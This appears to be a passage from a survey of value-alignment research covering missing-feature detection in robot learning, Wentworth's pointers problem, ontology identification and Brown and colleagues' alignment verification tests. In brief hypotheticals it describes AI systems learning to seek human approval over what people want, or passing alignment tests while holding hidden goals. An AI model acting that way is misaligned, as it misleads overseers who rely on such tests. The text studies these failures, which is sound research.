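The third result shows the main weakness of the test, which is that it does not detect a missing feature as long as some known feature varies with it. From the new starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. The robot could therefore explain those paths well, and nothing indicated that its explanation was wrong. Other people chose paths without regard to the laptop, and when the robot combined all twelve demonstrations, its confidence fell again.

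The fourth situation produced something close to a false alarm. By the robot's measure, the best path drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence doesn't show whether a feature is missing or the model of how people act is wrong.

The robot can also learn from someone who pushes the arm while it is moving. It estimates β by comparing the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. Suppose someone turns the cup upright and happens to lower it slightly. If the robot models only height, it will calculate that the push used far more force than was needed to lower the cup that much. It then treats the correction as one its features don't explain and learns little from it.

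In a study with another 12 people, this method did significantly better than one with a fixed β when the person's correction involved a feature that the robot lacked. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. This is understandable, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

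*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) says that later methods by Bobu and others let a robot ask for input about the specific feature it is missing. This resembles feature teaching, except that the learner starts the process and the teacher doesn't have to know the learner's worldview. The robot still has to notice that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues expect this to be harder for learners with richer hypothesis classes, since some rule will nearly always explain a single demonstration. Such a learner needs many varied demonstrations to rule out all of its wrong explanations.

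### Values that refer to the teacher's own model

Adding a feature is straightforward if both sides can identify it in the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that what a person values may have no counterpart that both sides can readily identify. A person's values are a function of the latent variables in their own model of the world. For example, people care about other people, trees and cars, whose existence they infer from what they see and hear.

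But people want these things to actually be well, not just to believe they are. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but she doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may learn that she wants atrocities kept out of the news.

The learner can't solve this problem by watching the teacher's actions instead. Her choices depend on her estimates, including the mistaken ones, and they reveal nothing about how much she values things she can't affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

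The AI therefore inherits her errors and predicts badly if it uses her model of the world, but if it uses its own better model, the things she values may not appear in it, as in the extreme case of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in her model, and what "correspond" should mean. Haug and colleagues' matrix A is a very simple answer to the same question, because it specifies exactly how the learner's features depend on the teacher's, but Wentworth argues that nobody can write down such a matrix for a real person.

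Researchers had already discussed a version of this problem under the name *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the things a model treats as real. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But if the programmers treat atoms as basic and the machine later discovers that atoms have parts, it has to work out what counts as carbon in its new model.

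One reply is that the difficulty has shrunk, because present-day language models can usually tell what people mean by "tree" or "diamond" and so evidently have something that corresponds to many human concepts. Wentworth himself expects this for "tree", since trees form a recurring pattern that even an alien could learn to recognise, and in his later work on natural latents he tries to determine when such agreement must occur. But a machine that knows what a person means doesn't necessarily pursue it. If it is trained with rewards for getting her approval, it may learn to aim for approval even though it understands that she wanted something else.

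Another reply, in a review published with Wentworth's essay, is that people don't have one fixed model of the world. They learn, so their values must already apply to many possible worlds. The review proposes a rough model that contains the things a person cares about and leaves most other details open. Each detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map from its states to states of the rough model, and the reward for a detailed state depends on the rough state it maps to. A physicist and a child could then value the same tree even though they describe it differently. The rough model never changes, however, so the proposal works only when the real world fits that model.

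Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, doubts that translation is the right aim, because a good translation may not exist. His example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI with the more detailed picture might have no variable for depression. It shouldn't persuade people that depression has been cured, or fall back on their cruder picture.

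Demski proposes instead that the AI use models that track what people care about better than people can themselves, judged by those people's own standards. For example, a patient may trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is more than her own, even if she can't follow the theory behind it. The AI therefore also has to learn what the person believes counts as good evidence.

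The ghost example shows why those standards matter. Suppose someone has always explained her honesty and family loyalty as ways of pleasing her ancestors' ghosts. When she learns that there are no ghosts, she might keep all, some or none of these values. Demski points out that she might not trust her first reaction and might want help thinking it through. A rule for matching one model's variables to another's can't determine which values she should keep.

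Demski's proposal assumes that people can recognise a better model. That is plausible for the psychiatrist, whose patients recover, but less plausible for an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow and whose results take decades to appear.

The discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* raises a further puzzle about a machine that could find the right translation from a small set of factual questions and answers. If the translation depends on human values, it is unclear where the machine got information about them, since the answers contained none. One participant suggests that it came from the assumption that every question has a true answer. That assumption is reasonable for most questions about diamonds, but much less so for Yudkowsky's question about life support, which the teacher herself may not have settled.

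### Certifying a goal with a few questions

A teacher might avoid some of these difficulties by testing the learner after it has finished learning. Brown and colleagues propose a test of a robot's values and show that, under strong assumptions, it needs only a handful of questions. They call a robot *exactly aligned* in an environment if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward. The robot's own reward can differ from the tester's, since different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

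The proof assumes that the robot always maximises its own reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Take any state in which action a is one of the best by the tester's standards and action b is not. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the feature expectations from taking each action and then following her best policy. The test checks whether the robot's weights w′ satisfy

w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

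for every such state and pair of actions. If they do, no single departure from the tester's best actions can benefit the robot, and it follows that no longer series of departures can either. Every policy that is best for the robot is then also best for her. The inequality has to be strict, because a robot with all its weights at zero would otherwise pass and could do anything.

Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop them. In one example, a robot crosses an island where the reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. The tester only needs to ask whether the robot prefers a path that reaches the goal to one that crosses more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares to water.

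The number of questions depends on what she can ask about. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states an action can lead to.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for exact alignment |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
| The values it expects from states and actions | At most k(d + 1) |
| Its preference between two paths | Depends on the task, two on the island |
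| Its action in chosen states | No number is enough |

Testing a robot's actions can't prove that it has learned the intended goal, because a robot that is indifferent between two actions may choose the right one during the test and the wrong one later. In simulations, such tests were still often accurate.

When the tester can't write down her reward, Brown and colleagues build the test from her preferences between pairs of paths. In a driving simulation with an artificial tester, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time. That is far from a guarantee, but the pilot was too small to show how much of the error came from inconsistent answers and how much from features that the robot and the people didn't share.

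Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the tester and the robot use the same features. Suppose the robot on the island also gets a reward of 1,000 for stepping on a flower, a feature the tester never thought of. If neither question involves a path with flowers, the robot answers both correctly but may later walk through the water to reach a flower. The questions put no limit on the weight of a feature that doesn't vary in them.

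A robot that lacks one of the tester's features can also pass the test. If all the water in the questions lies at the edge of the map, a robot that has no feature for water but avoids edges will give the same answers as one that avoids water. It will still cross lakes inland. The two questions were enough only because, when the robot and tester shared the same features, a robot with a different goal could not answer both correctly.

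Brown and colleagues offer several reasons why the assumption may be acceptable. The features can be as complex as necessary, and a neural network can learn them. A robot may be able to detect a missing feature and ask about it. Even if the features don't match perfectly, a test based on similar ones may still be useful. Detection is the weak point, because Bobu and colleagues' robot failed to notice a missing feature when a known feature varied with it. The same correlation can let a robot pass the test for the wrong reasons.

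They also prove that two questions are enough to check a robot across infinitely many environments, even if the reward isn't a weighted sum of known features. But each question requires the robot's entire policy in a specially built environment, and the proof assumes that all the environments have the same states and reward. A tester who doubts that the robot describes the world as she does can instead test its behaviour in randomly chosen situations, which doesn't require shared features.
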